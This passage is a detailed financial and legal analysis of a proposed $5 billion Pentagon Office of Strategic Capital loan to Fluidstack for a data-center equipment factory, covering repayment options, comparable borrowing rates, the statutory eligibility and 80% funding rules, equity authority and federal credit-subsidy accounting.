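The collateral also depends on which Fluidstack company borrows the money, and no report names it. The tenant at Lake Mariner is Fluidstack USA I Inc., a Delaware corporation, and in August 2025 its address for legal notices was care of Fluidstack Ltd. in London. If OSC lent to a new subsidiary that owned only the factory, it could claim on the factory but not on the data-center business, unless the parent guaranteed the loan.

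### Three ways to repay a factory loan

How Fluidstack would repay the loan isn't public. It could use income from selling parts to other companies, savings on its own data centers, or its general income.

If the loan carried 6% interest and Fluidstack repaid it in equal annual payments over 15 years, both illustrative assumptions, the company would owe about $515 million a year, more than three-quarters of its expected 2026 revenue. Deferring the payments would help at first but increase the amount owed later. If interest built up unpaid for ten years, as on OSC's loan to Mare Liberum, the $5 billion would grow to nearly $9 billion.

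Selling equipment to other companies would bring in money from outside Fluidstack, so a problem at one of its sites would not necessarily stop the loan payments. But the orders might never come. If 10% of sales were left over to repay the loan, which is again an assumption, Fluidstack would need to sell more than $5 billion of equipment a year. That is about a quarter of today's US market for data-center electrical equipment, which Wood Mackenzie estimates at $20 billion. Fluidstack would be competing with established manufacturers, and some likely buyers are rival data-center builders that might prefer not to depend on it.

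Data centers that Fluidstack rents may not buy its hardware. At River Bend, where Fluidstack is the tenant, Hut 8 hired the engineering company Jacobs to build the site, and Jacobs ordered the complete equipment package from another manufacturer, Vertiv, according to King & Spalding (2026).

Fluidstack could put savings on its own sites toward the loan if its factory can make modules for less than a supplier would charge. Based on Hut 8's bonds, River Bend costs about $14 million per megawatt, excluding the customer's chips. If the factory equipped 800 MW a year, enough for one 400 MW Blackbird site every six months, saving just under 5% of that cost would cover the loan payments. At half that output, it would have to save about 9%.

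But the landlord usually pays for the building, so it would get the saving unless Fluidstack sold it the modules at a profit or negotiated a lower rent. Fluidstack could also get the saving by building and owning more sites itself, but it would have to borrow far more. Finishing sites sooner might be worth more than cheaper equipment, because customers would start paying earlier. Either way, the factory's only customer would be Fluidstack's data-center business, so a slump there would leave the factory without orders when the company was shortest of cash.

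Fluidstack could repay the loan from its general income, which is what its data centers earn after rent, power and staff. Repayment would then not depend on the factory making money, which would help if production turned out to be slow or expensive. But it would depend on a margin that Fluidstack has never published, and the company would have to pay its landlords first to keep the sites that produce the income.

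Of the three, sales under firm contracts with outside buyers would give a lender the most assurance of repayment, particularly if the buyers had to pay whether or not they took delivery. Such contracts would give the factory committed income, roughly as a lease does for a data center. OSC may well ask for a mixture, with Fluidstack promising to buy a minimum amount and the parent company guaranteeing the loan.

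### How much depends on Anthropic

Two of the three sources of repayment depend heavily on Anthropic continuing to expand and pay. Its recent results are strong. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier, and it kept about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

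Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity is delivered. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. Its IPO filing redacts the total of its computing commitments, but Reuters reported in September that about 80% of an earlier figure of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that 80% includes Fluidstack's contracts, but if it does, Fluidstack's income is safer than it would be if Anthropic had a customer's ordinary right to leave.

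Lenders now generally worry about customers' rights to leave their contracts. Lawyers who work on data-center finance told Bloomberg that they had seen contracts that let the customer leave after a delay of 180 days or more (*Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*). If Fluidstack has signed such contracts, it could lose a customer as well as several months' revenue because a transformer arrived late.

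Anthropic, Fluidstack's main customer, can also rent directly from a landlord instead of through Fluidstack. In July, TeraWulf, one of Fluidstack's main landlords, disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counts this lease among Anthropic's own commitments.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon, which would make the loan, has also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

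Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

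Newspim's account of the loan talks mentions Fluidstack's reliance on Anthropic but not the designation. No public evidence shows that the designation has played any part in the negotiations. It would affect a lender most directly if it reduced Anthropic's revenue enough to change what Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and no published figure shows whether it could.

### What the loan is worth to Fluidstack

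Each percentage point of interest costs $50 million a year while the full $5 billion is outstanding. The loan's value depends on the gap between OSC's rate and what private lenders would charge. No rate has been published for Fluidstack's own borrowing, so the comparison has to rely on other AI companies, which have paid very different rates in 2026.

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, while its unsecured bonds were yielding about 17.5%, according to Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* (2 December). In mid-October, KSL's *Private credit roundup* had reported 15% to 16% on some CoreWeave bonds. In September, AI borrowers rated one step below investment grade were paying 9% to 10%, and weaker ones faced up to 15%, according to CNA's *AI borrowers face tough sell in risky corners of US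 credit market*. Bloomberg reported in November that another neocloud, Volta, had to offer more than 11% on a $5 billion loan, the same size as the one proposed for Fluidstack.

The table compares these rates with the same illustrative 6% from OSC. The last column shows what the saving from the cheaper loan would be worth as a lump sum today if Fluidstack repaid the loan in equal annual amounts over 15 years. Where the rate is a range, the calculation uses the midpoint.

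| Private borrowing in 2026 | Rate | Extra interest per year on $5 billion | Value today of borrowing at 6% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend bonds, with Google's backstop (April) | 6.2% | $10 million | $60 million |
| CoreWeave's next loan, secured by chips | 7–7.5% | $50–75 million | $0.4 billion |
| AI borrowers just below investment grade (September) | 9–10% | $150–200 million | $1.0 billion |
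| Volta's $5 billion loan (November) | 11% | $250 million | $1.3 billion |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds (December) | 17.5% | $575 million | $2.3 billion |

Volta is probably the closest match, being a neocloud that borrowed the same amount. On that comparison the Pentagon would be saving Fluidstack about $250 million a year at first. If OSC charged 8%, the saving would fall to $150 million. A new factory could be a harder sell than Volta's loan, because it has neither Google's backstop nor, as far as anyone has reported, customers under long contracts. On the other hand, if a strong company guaranteed the factory's sales, private lenders might charge much less than 11%, and the Pentagon's money would be worth correspondingly less. (The government's own expected loss is a separate calculation, since part of what private lenders charge is profit and compensation for uncertainty.)

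The loan has become more valuable since the talks were first reported. Reuters found that the extra interest investors demand on data-center project bonds over safe benchmarks rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points in the three months to early December. On $5 billion, that increase comes to $59 million a year.

Getting the money at all may matter more to Fluidstack than the interest rate. More than 30 bankers, fund managers and others in data-center finance all told Bloomberg that raising cash had become much harder than a few months earlier. One large European bank was close to the limit of what it could lend to the industry. A Pentagon loan would let Fluidstack avoid competing for scarce private financing.

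Fluidstack's main alternative is to sell more shares. At the reported $18 billion valuation, raising $5 billion that way would give the new investors about 22% of the company. With a loan, the existing owners would keep that share, except for any stock or warrants OSC took.

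## What the law lets the Pentagon lend for

OSC had no power to lend when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced it on 1 December 2022. Officials worried that China made critical items for some American weapons, and that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had exposed weak supply chains, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Breaking Defense reported in the office's early days that the Pentagon could not run a federal credit program, although 118 other government offices could. So OSC began by working through partners. In one joint program, the Small Business Administration lends to private investment funds that back critical technologies, and OSC had approved the first 13 funds by October 2024, according to Defense News.

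Congress gave the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC) its own lending power in December 2023. The defense policy act for fiscal 2024 wrote the office into permanent law (10 U.S.C. 149) and set up a pilot program of loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance. The first direct loans offered were for factories and equipment, at $10 million to $150 million each. By the time applications closed in February 2025, OSC had received more than 200, requesting a total of $8.9 billion when $984 million was available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026).

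President Trump's budget law of July 2025 then raised the amount OSC could lend about two-hundredfold. The office was not ready for the increase. Two months later, it had perhaps fewer than ten employees, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Some Ideas for the Office of Strategic Capital* (2025).

### The lending ceiling

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists four amounts that OSC may lend or guarantee:

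| Where the authority comes from | Ceiling | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| First equipment loans | $984 million | Factories and equipment that support a covered technology |
| 2025 budget law | $100 billion | Critical minerals and related industries |
| 2025 budget law | $100 billion | Covered technologies, the fields listed in section 149 |
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $4.4 billion | The section 149 lending program |

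These add up to about $205.4 billion, at least $4.6 billion short of the "over $210 billion" that OSC's director, David Lorch, cited in mid-2026. A draft House spending bill for fiscal 2027 contained another $2.16 billion of loan authority, according to Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). That would raise the total to only $207.5 billion. Lorch may have included an appropriation missing from the list above, but nobody has published a breakdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer's figure of $100 billion seems to count only half of what the 2025 law provided.

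The discrepancy makes no practical difference to Fluidstack. Its loan would most naturally come from the $100 billion for covered technologies and would use 5% of it. The fiscal 2026 appropriation alone could not support a $5 billion loan.

Each loan uses some of the subsidy money that Congress supplied with the ceiling, and the White House budget office has to release the borrowing authority before OSC can lend. By August 2026 the budget office had released $4.13 billion, according to OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account*. The latest addition was $820 million, the same amount as OSC's July commitment to Performance Drone Works. A $5 billion loan to Fluidstack would need more borrowing authority than OSC had received for all its direct loans by then.

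### Would Fluidstack and its factory qualify?

Fluidstack would easily qualify as a borrower. Section 149 allows loans to any corporation, partnership or joint venture, among others, and does not require a company to be American-owned. Fluidstack's London origins should not disqualify it, particularly if the borrower is a US subsidiary, although OSC did limit its first equipment loans to US-based companies with facilities in the United States. Two or more eligible companies can also apply as a "strategic alliance", so Fluidstack could in principle borrow with its suppliers.

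The technology requirement is harder to meet. A loan has to be for a technology in one of 34 covered categories, and the list does not mention data centers, AI, electrical grid equipment or cooling. Some data-center parts clearly belong in a category anyway, but for others Fluidstack would have to rely on "advanced manufacturing", which the law does not define.

| What the factory would make | Most likely category | How well it fits |
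|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Battery storage | Clearly |
| Optical transceivers | Optical communications | Clearly |
| Processors and power semiconductors | Five categories for microelectronics, from design to packaging | Clearly |
| Steel for transformer cores | Advanced bulk materials, or critical minerals and materials | Plausibly |
| Servers | Microelectronics assembly, or edge computing | Doubtful |
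| Electrical skids and finished modules | Advanced manufacturing | Depends on what that term means |
| Transformers, switchgear and cooling units | Advanced manufacturing | Depends on what that term means |

Batteries have the best precedent. In August, OSC conditionally committed $1.4 billion to Sila Nanotechnologies for battery materials and lithium-ion battery production, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Investing More Than $2 Billion In Batteries, Critical Minerals And Magnets*. It is doubtful that servers count as "microelectronics assembly", which normally means putting chips into their protective packages, not bolting finished boards into a cabinet. Edge computing means processing data close to where people or machines produce it, which is nearly the opposite of sending it to a 400 MW campus.

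"Advanced manufacturing" could mean either a type of product or a way of making things. If it means a type of product, it covers industrial robots and 3D printers but not an ordinary transformer painted by a robot. If it means a way of making things, a highly automated factory could qualify whatever it produced. The reported loan to Hadrian seems to depend on this second, broader meaning, since it would pay for a dozen automated factories making various kinds of military equipment. Fluidstack's factory would have a reasonable claim to qualify on the same basis, and its use of robots would help.

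OSC has already lent, or promised to lend, for products that the list does not name. The list has no category for drones, so the office must have placed Performance Drone Works under a broader one, such as autonomous mobile robots or advanced manufacturing. Its rules for the first equipment loans required only that the factory support a covered technology "either directly or indirectly". A maker of power equipment for computer chips might pass that test, although the statute's definition does not include that wording.

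On the other hand, Congress has added categories when it wanted OSC to finance something new. The list began with 31. Congress added maritime infrastructure and critical minerals in December 2024, then nuclear energy a year later. It has not added grid equipment or data centers, despite the shortages. That doesn't exclude them, but it weakens the argument that "advanced manufacturing" was always broad enough to cover any useful factory.

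### Civilian use and military need

The technology must not have *only* defense uses. Data-center parts obviously pass, because almost all the buyers are civilian.

Section 149 also requires the lending program to support technologies that "meet the needs of the Department of Defense". This may be the harder requirement for Fluidstack to meet. OSC could argue that the armed forces need the same transformers, batteries and computing capacity as everyone else, or that a domestic supplier would be valuable in a crisis. That argument would be stronger if the factory sold to the military or to many data-center companies, and harder to make if most of the output went into buildings for Anthropic, which the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk.

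### How OSC must choose

The law requires OSC to consider three criteria when choosing between applications for eligible projects. Projects don't have to meet a minimum standard on any of them, and the director can add other criteria.

- **The national security or economic interests of the United States.** The word "or" makes this easy to satisfy. Even if OSC could show little military benefit at this stage, relieving a shortage of electrical equipment would count as an economic interest.
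- **Whether the money would let the project go ahead sooner.** Fluidstack already makes modules in Glendale, and other companies are building similar factories without a known OSC loan. But OSC doesn't have to show that the project would never happen otherwise, only that it would happen later. A new transformer factory or a large expansion would be easier to justify than work that Fluidstack has already paid for. The law does let OSC refinance existing costs, although it is hard to see how that would speed up a finished project.
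- **Creditworthiness.** OSC must have a rating system that gives "a reasonable assurance of repayment". Firm orders for the factory or a guarantee from the parent company would help Fluidstack here.

OSC's power to make new loans expires on 1 October 2028. That gives Fluidstack just under 22 months from early December 2026. Loans already outstanding then can continue on the same terms, but the statute does not spell out whether a conditional commitment signed before the deadline would be enough. The safer course would be to sign the binding loan agreement by then. (The money in the 2025 law lasts until 30 September 2029, so OSC could not use it for new loans in the final year unless Congress extended the program.)

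### What the statute requires of the loan itself

The law lets OSC offer generous terms. OSC must charge at least the interest rate the US Treasury pays to borrow for a similar period, unless the defense secretary finds the investment vital to national security. It doesn't have to charge extra for the risk that Fluidstack fails. The loan can last up to 50 years. Fluidstack could repay it early without a penalty, so it could switch to private lenders if their rates fell.

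The law is stricter about bankruptcy, where other investors' claims normally can't rank ahead of OSC's loan, though the director can waive this rule to reduce the risk to repayment. But the rule gives OSC little protection if the borrower has few assets. Section 149 does not require collateral, so OSC would have to negotiate for it.

### Does Fluidstack need $20 billion from elsewhere?

Section 149 could prevent the loan in its reported form. It allows OSC to make a direct loan only if at least 80% of the technology's total funding comes from outside the federal government.

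Banner and Backbone's commentary on the Hadrian talks, *A Trump Jr.-Backed Startup Asked for a Pentagon Loan*, reads this as limiting the federal share to 20%. A $15 billion loan to Hadrian would then require at least $60 billion from elsewhere. A $5 billion loan to Fluidstack would require at least $20 billion, which is more than the company's reported valuation of $18 billion.

The rule is still in force. It appears in the original 2023 act, which the Department of Defense posted as *Sec 903 FY24 NDAA* (2024), and in the official code as it stood before the latest amendments, GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Congress changed other parts of section 149 in December 2025 but left the rule's wording unchanged, as the current text in PolicyRisk's *§149 Office of Strategic Capital* shows. Another clause explicitly applies the rule to the lending program. The 2025 budget law put its money into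 the account that section 149 created for that program, so using that money is not an obvious way around the rule.

Yet OSC's deals do not seem to follow it:

| Borrower | Proposed OSC loan | Other money reported | Non-federal share | Non-federal money needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeoLabs | $150 million | $150 million of co-investment | 50% | $600 million |
| Vulcan Elements | $620 million | $550 million private, $50 million from the Commerce Department | 45% | $2.7 billion |
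| Hadrian (amount disputed) | $15 billion | $10 billion private | 40% | $60 billion |
| Fluidstack | $5 billion | None | Unknown | $20 billion |

Popular Information's *Trump Jr.-backed startup receives $620 million Pentagon loan* describes the loan to Vulcan Elements, which makes rare-earth magnets, as part of a $1.4 billion package that also involves ReElement Technologies. Even if the rest of the package were private money, the non-federal share would be only 52%.

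OSC might be using one of several other readings:

- **Earlier private investment counts.** The law refers to capital for "the specific technology", not for the factory or the loan project. LeoLabs might reach 80% if OSC included money that investors had already put in. This is much less convincing for Vulcan, which had around 30 employees when Popular Information wrote about the loan. It would need $2.7 billion of private money unless OSC counted investment in magnets by other companies.
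- **The new loan doesn't count.** The law measures the share "as of the time of the investment". OSC could take that to mean the position just before it lends. A company with only private backers would then pass however much it borrowed from OSC, but the rule would hardly restrict anything.
- **The borrower can find the rest later.** These deals were conditional or still under discussion, so more private money could arrive before OSC makes the loan. LeoLabs would need four times the co-investment announced.

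Whether Fluidstack can reach the $20 billion depends largely on what the "specific technology" is. If it is a parts factory, the roughly $2.4 billion in equity that Fluidstack has reportedly raised falls far short, even if all of it went into the factory. If it is modular data centers in general, Anthropic's planned $50 billion of spending with Fluidstack could easily cover the amount. But much of that money is only planned, and the law refers to capital already "provided" when the investment takes place.

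A loan guarantee would avoid the 80% rule, which applies only to direct loans. Nobody has reported that Fluidstack and OSC are considering one.

The strict reading fits the wording best, but it is a poor fit for a program this large. If OSC lent the whole $200 billion from the 2025 law directly, borrowers would need $800 billion from non-federal sources. Congress may not have intended that, but it didn't change the rule when it had the chance five months later. The Congressional Research Service's overview of OSC does not mention the 80% requirement, and OSC has not publicly explained how it calculates the share. The text and the deals so far do not settle which reading is correct.

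A loan that broke the rule might also be difficult to challenge. Since December 2025, section 149 has provided that any loan agreement the director signs is "conclusively presumed" to comply with the section. Banner and Backbone argues that Congress therefore has to ask its questions before OSC signs. The Pentagon still has to obey the 80% rule, but the clause gives Fluidstack and any private lenders some protection if someone later objects to the calculation.

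### Could the Pentagon take shares or warrants?

Section 149 allows OSC to provide loans, guarantees and technical assistance. It does not mention buying shares.

The law is less clear on warrants, because a borrower can give them to OSC as part of the price of a loan. The defense secretary may attach "other terms and conditions" to the loan, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a warrant is one of them. Many of the government's recent equity investments are warrants attached to ordinary loans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How outdated budget rules are holding back American industrial policy*. In the Vulcan deal, the Pentagon is to receive warrants, while the Commerce Department takes $50 million of equity.

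The Energy Department similarly received warrants for 5% of Lithium Americas after agreeing to defer $182 million of payments on a $2.26 billion loan, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals*. But the department lends under its own program, so the example doesn't settle what OSC can do.

A much bolder case came at the end of August 2026, when the White House announced that OSC would take 35% of North American Blue Energy Partners, an oil company operating in Venezuela, at "no cost to the American taxpayer" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump’s Venezuela deal draws scrutiny of obscure Pentagon office*, Semafor). Oil is not a covered technology, and the announcement suggests that OSC was not getting the stake in return for a loan. A US official nevertheless called it "a very standard deal" and said OSC had made several similar ones, according to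 PBS's *Chevron expected to expand oil operations in Venezuela, U.S. official says*.

Congress had considered letting OSC take equity stakes and decided not to. The White House budget office asked Congress to include authority for equity stakes in the defense policy act for fiscal 2026. An amendment by Representative Mark Messmer, an Indiana Republican, added such a power for OSC to the House bill, according to Defense Daily's *Amendment To House Defense Bill Would Allow DoD Office To Acquire Equity*. The final act left it out. An unnamed person familiar with the process told Semafor that Congress had made clear by doing so that OSC lacked the authority (Mueller, 2026, *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power*).

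That may overstate what the omission proves, because lawmakers drop provisions for many reasons and courts are often reluctant to interpret an existing law by looking at a failed bill. The stronger argument against buying shares is that section 149 lists the kinds of help OSC can give, and shares are not among them. The White House's request also suggests that its officials did not think the existing law was clear.

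The Pentagon has cited other laws to justify stakes it took outside OSC, such as its $400 million investment in the rare-earths company MP Materials. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) examined two of these laws, the Defense Production Act and the law behind the Pentagon's industrial-base fund, and concluded that neither clearly allows the purchases. It left open whether the department's broad power to set contract terms might provide a better basis. Later in September, Semafor reported on a legal opinion, prepared with help from the White House, that set out the administration's rationale for stakes in more than half a dozen companies (Mueller, 2026, *‘This pushes the boundaries’*).

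The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would explicitly authorize OSC to buy equity, but only in critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. OSC could invest no more than $500 million in one company and could not hold board seats, according to DeHaven (2026), in *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*. At Fluidstack's reported $18 billion valuation, $500 million would buy less than 3% of the company. The authority would last until 2037. It was still a proposal in November, when a coalition of advocacy groups urged Congress to drop it, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*.

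If that bill became law, OSC could probably buy Fluidstack shares to support battery production but not transformers, cooling units or servers. It might still be able to attach a warrant to a loan for those other parts if the final law did not treat warrants as equity investments. But a narrow list of permitted sectors might make such a warrant harder to defend than it is now, because the Pentagon could no longer argue that Congress had left the matter open.

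## What a $5 billion loan would cost the federal budget

Fluidstack is supposed to repay the $5 billion loan, so the federal budget would not count the full amount as spending. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital budgets only for the amount it expects to lose over the life of the loan, known as the credit subsidy, and borrows the rest from the Treasury. The subsidy could be around $500 million, close to nothing, or even negative, depending mainly on the interest rate and the risk of default.

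### How the government calculates the cost

The Department of Energy's *Credit Subsidy*, a guide to the department's own loan program, sets out the formula that all federal lenders use:

Credit subsidy = present value of what the government pays out − present value of what it expects to get back

The second part includes principal, interest, fees and anything the government recovers after a default. Present value is what future payments are worth today, and the act requires agencies to calculate it using the Treasury's borrowing rates. Staff and other administrative costs don't count.

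Suppose OSC lends $100 million for one year at 6%, while the Treasury can borrow at 4%. The borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, in which case OSC recovers 45% of what it is owed.

1. The borrower owes $106 million. OSC has a 90% chance of receiving all of it and a 10% chance of receiving $47.7 million, so on average it expects $100.2 million.
2. Discounted at 4% for one year, that is worth $96.3 million today.
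3. The subsidy is the difference between $100 million and $96.3 million, or $3.7 million.

OSC takes the $3.7 million from money Congress has appropriated and borrows $96.3 million from the Treasury. A year later it owes the Treasury $100.2 million with interest, which is what it expects to collect.

If the chance of default were only 3%, OSC would expect to collect about $104.3 million, worth $100.2 million today. The government would then expect to gain about $0.2 million, which is called a negative subsidy.

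OSC can lend only after Congress has appropriated money to cover the subsidy cost of its loans, according to section 149 in CustomsMobile's copy of the law.

### From $25 million to $680 million

OSC can't calculate the subsidy on the Fluidstack loan until it knows the terms, but several published figures are available for comparison. Four of them equal the subsidy money in an appropriation divided by the lending it was meant to support. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2024 appropriation comes from OpenOMB's *Defense Industrial Base Investment Credit Program* (2024).

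| Basis for the estimate | Subsidy money | Lending | Subsidy rate | Cost of a $5 billion loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 law, critical minerals | $500 million | $100 billion | 0.5% | $25 million |
| 2025 law, covered technologies | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% | $50 million |
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $97.8 million | $4.4 billion | 2.2% | $111 million |
| Fiscal 2024 appropriation | $49.2 million | $984 million | 5% | $250 million |
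| White House budget office's assumption for fiscal 2026 | – | – | 9.97% | $499 million |
| OSC's first $150 million loan, if the match is right | $20.5 million | $150 million | 13.6% | $682 million |

The low rates in the first two rows are the money Congress supplied divided by the lending limit it set, not forecasts of what the loans will cost. The money may not be enough to reach the limit. If loans cost 10% on average, the $1 billion for covered technologies would support $10 billion of lending, well below the $100 billion limit. The two appropriations together would support $15 billion of the $200 billion allowed.

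The Office of Management and Budget's rate of nearly 10%, published in its *Federal Credit Supplement* (2026), is the closest thing to an official forecast. The supplement labels the rate a notional estimate, and the final figure will depend on each contract.

The last row is an inference. OpenOMB's *Defense Industrial Base Investment Credit Program* shows that OSC committed $20.46 million of its critical-minerals subsidy in fiscal 2025. OSC lent $150 million to the rare-earths company MP Materials that year, a loan described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requests more than $20B for strategic capital loan program in 2027*. If the full $20.46 million went to that loan, the subsidy rate was 13.6%.

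### What is behind the 10% estimate

The budget office assumes a 12-year loan at 4.97% interest, with three years before repayments begin. It expects missed payments to add up to 33.9% of the amount lent, and OSC to recover 45% of what borrowers miss. On a $5 billion loan, those assumptions produce the following costs in today's money:

- Defaults, after recoveries, cost about $734 million.
- Interest above the Treasury's own borrowing cost brings in about $223 million.
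- Fees bring in about $13 million.

The total cost to the federal budget would be just under $500 million. This estimate is based on averages for a whole program, and a single loan is much more likely to be repaid in full or to cause a large loss than to cost the average amount.

The budget office is more optimistic about the Commerce Department's loans for semiconductor factories. It expects missed payments of about 21% and a subsidy of 3.1%. At that rate, a $5 billion loan would cost $155 million. That program may be a fair comparison for a large new factory, but an established chipmaker is a safer borrower than Fluidstack.

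The loan's cost to the budget depends heavily on its interest rate. The rough estimates in the table below use the budget office's repayment schedule and assume that the Treasury borrows at about 4.3%, which the office's figures imply. They also assume that OSC collects only interest for the first three years, then equal installments of principal. A negative number means that the government expects to make money on the loan.

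| Interest rate | Cost with the budget office's expected losses | Cost with half those losses |
|---|---|---|
| 4.97% | $500 million | $130 million |
| 6% | $210 million | −$180 million |
| 7% | −$80 million | −$490 million |

At an interest rate of just under 7%, the loan would need no subsidy money even if OSC expected the same losses as the budget office. But raising the rate reduces the subsidy only up to a point, because higher payments also make default more likely.

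OSC may not want to charge that much. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) argues that the office needs the flexibility to avoid charging growing companies "undue cash interest." It also says many of these companies will likely need subsidy rates above 10%.

### What the apportionment records show

The budget office releases money and borrowing authority through documents called apportionments. The apportionments for OSC's loans list each loan by number and amount but don't name the borrowers.

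The sixth version for fiscal 2026 brought the borrowing authority to $4.13 billion, for eight loans. By the eighth version, apparently from the second half of August, the budget office had raised it to $6.68 billion. OpenOMB shows these lines:

| Line | Amount | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing authority | $6.68 billion | The most OSC may borrow from the Treasury for these loans |
| Expected collections and other income | $321 million | Money that OSC expects to come in |
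| Thirteen direct loans | $6.65 billion | The amounts OSC may lend |
| Interest paid to the Treasury | $280 million | Interest on what OSC borrows |
| Negative subsidy | $71 million | Expected gains, which OSC passes to a separate Treasury account |

The largest loan is $1.4 billion, far less than the proposed $5 billion. That is the same amount as OSC's August commitment to Sila Nanotechnologies. Two other loans match the amounts for Performance Drone Works ($820 million) and Vulcan Elements ($620 million).

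We can learn little from that about the state of the Fluidstack talks, because this version apparently predates the Journal's story. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, so a loan signed now would need a new release. No apportionment for a loan of about $5 billion had become public by early December.

An apportionment does not guarantee a loan. In the eighth version, the budget office cut an $80 million loan to zero "due to termination of the project" and added a different $80 million loan under another appropriation. The two may be connected, but the record includes no explanation.

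The negative subsidy means that OSC expects to make money on some of its loans. The expected gain of $71 million is about 1% of total lending, but it varies by loan. When the budget office added two small loans totaling $106 million, expected gains rose by $0.5 million, according to OpenOMB's record of the change. The $820 million loan added nothing, while the next three loans, totaling $1.95 billion, added $27 million.

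The records also raise doubts about the 10% estimate. In each of the last four versions, borrowing authority rose by exactly the face value of the loans added, minus the one canceled. If OSC expected to lose 10% on a loan, it would normally borrow only 90% of the amount and take the rest from its subsidy money. Expected collections also rose just enough to cover the increases in interest and negative subsidy, which leaves no obvious room for a subsidy payment.

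The simplest explanation is that OSC expects these loans to break even or better. But the borrowing authority might be an upper limit, with the actual split decided later. A footnote to the July 2025 apportionment for OSC's first $150 million loan supports the second explanation. According to OpenOMB, the footnote made the exact split depend on the Pentagon's final estimate of the subsidy.

### Does OSC have enough subsidy money?

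OSC began fiscal 2026 with $1.48 billion left from the 2025 law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first planned to hold back $1.1 billion of this for fiscal 2027 to 2029, then released all of it for use in 2026. In March, OMB (2026) also apportioned $186.8 million from annual appropriations, including $89 million carried over from the previous year.

How much subsidy money is left depends on the subsidy rate. The August record lists about $6.2 billion of loans under the 2025 law. If these cost 10% on average, they would use about $620 million and leave roughly $860 million. The $1.5 billion Wolfspeed commitment in October would use another $150 million at the same rate. The Fluidstack loan would then use $500 million of the remaining $710 million.

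But OSC may not be able to use all $710 million for Fluidstack. Up to $480 million of the original balance is for critical minerals and related industries, and $1 billion is for covered technologies. The loan records don't show which allocation each earlier loan drew on. If most drew on the $1 billion, there might not be enough left for Fluidstack at 10%.

If the earlier loans do break even, nearly all the money is still available. Fluidstack's loan would then use half of the covered-technology funds if its subsidy rate were 10%.

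### If the estimate is wrong

The subsidy is an estimate of the average loss, so the actual loss could be larger. If Fluidstack drew the full $5 billion and failed before repaying anything, and OSC recovered 45%, the government would lose about $2.75 billion before interest, which is $2.25 billion more than the $500 million it had budgeted.

Agencies update their estimates every year, and the budget records the change as a "reestimate". If a loan turns out worse than expected, standing legal authority covers the extra cost without a new vote in Congress. Only the first estimate has to fit within the money Congress appropriated, so an agency that wants to lend more has a reason to be optimistic about defaults, although the budget office has to approve its figures.

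If OSC later let Fluidstack postpone payments to avoid a default, it might have to budget separately for the cost of doing so as a loan modification, under the procedures in the Office of Management and Budget's budget manual (2025).

These estimates receive limited outside checking. For smaller credit programs, the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* uses the administration's own forecasts of payments and defaults.

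### The argument over Treasury rates

The main objection to this method is that it makes risky loans look too cheap. It includes the average expected loss but not the added risk that losses will come when the whole economy is weak. Private investors want to be paid for that risk, which economists call market risk. Making many different loans doesn't eliminate it, because a recession hurts most borrowers at once.

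Fluidstack's loan would probably carry considerable market risk. The company relies heavily on AI spending, so it would be most likely to default in a slump that also reduced the value of its factory and hurt OSC's other technology borrowers.

The alternative is fair-value accounting, which estimates what a private lender would pay for the right to receive the loan's repayments. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that all new federal loans and guarantees in 2027 would save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime under the 1990 act's rules, but cost it $51.9 billion on a fair-value basis. Mortgage guarantees, housing programs and student loans account for nearly two-thirds of that difference, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for OSC.

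The neocloud Volta had to offer 11% on its own $5 billion loan, which gives a rough market rate for Fluidstack. If OSC charged 7% on the same 12-year schedule as before, the official subsidy would be slightly negative under the budget office's expected losses, meaning the budget would show a small gain. But a private lender that wanted 11% would value those repayments at only about $4 billion, so the fair-value cost would be around $1 billion. If a strong company guaranteed the loan, the market rate would be lower and the gap between the official and fair-value costs would shrink.

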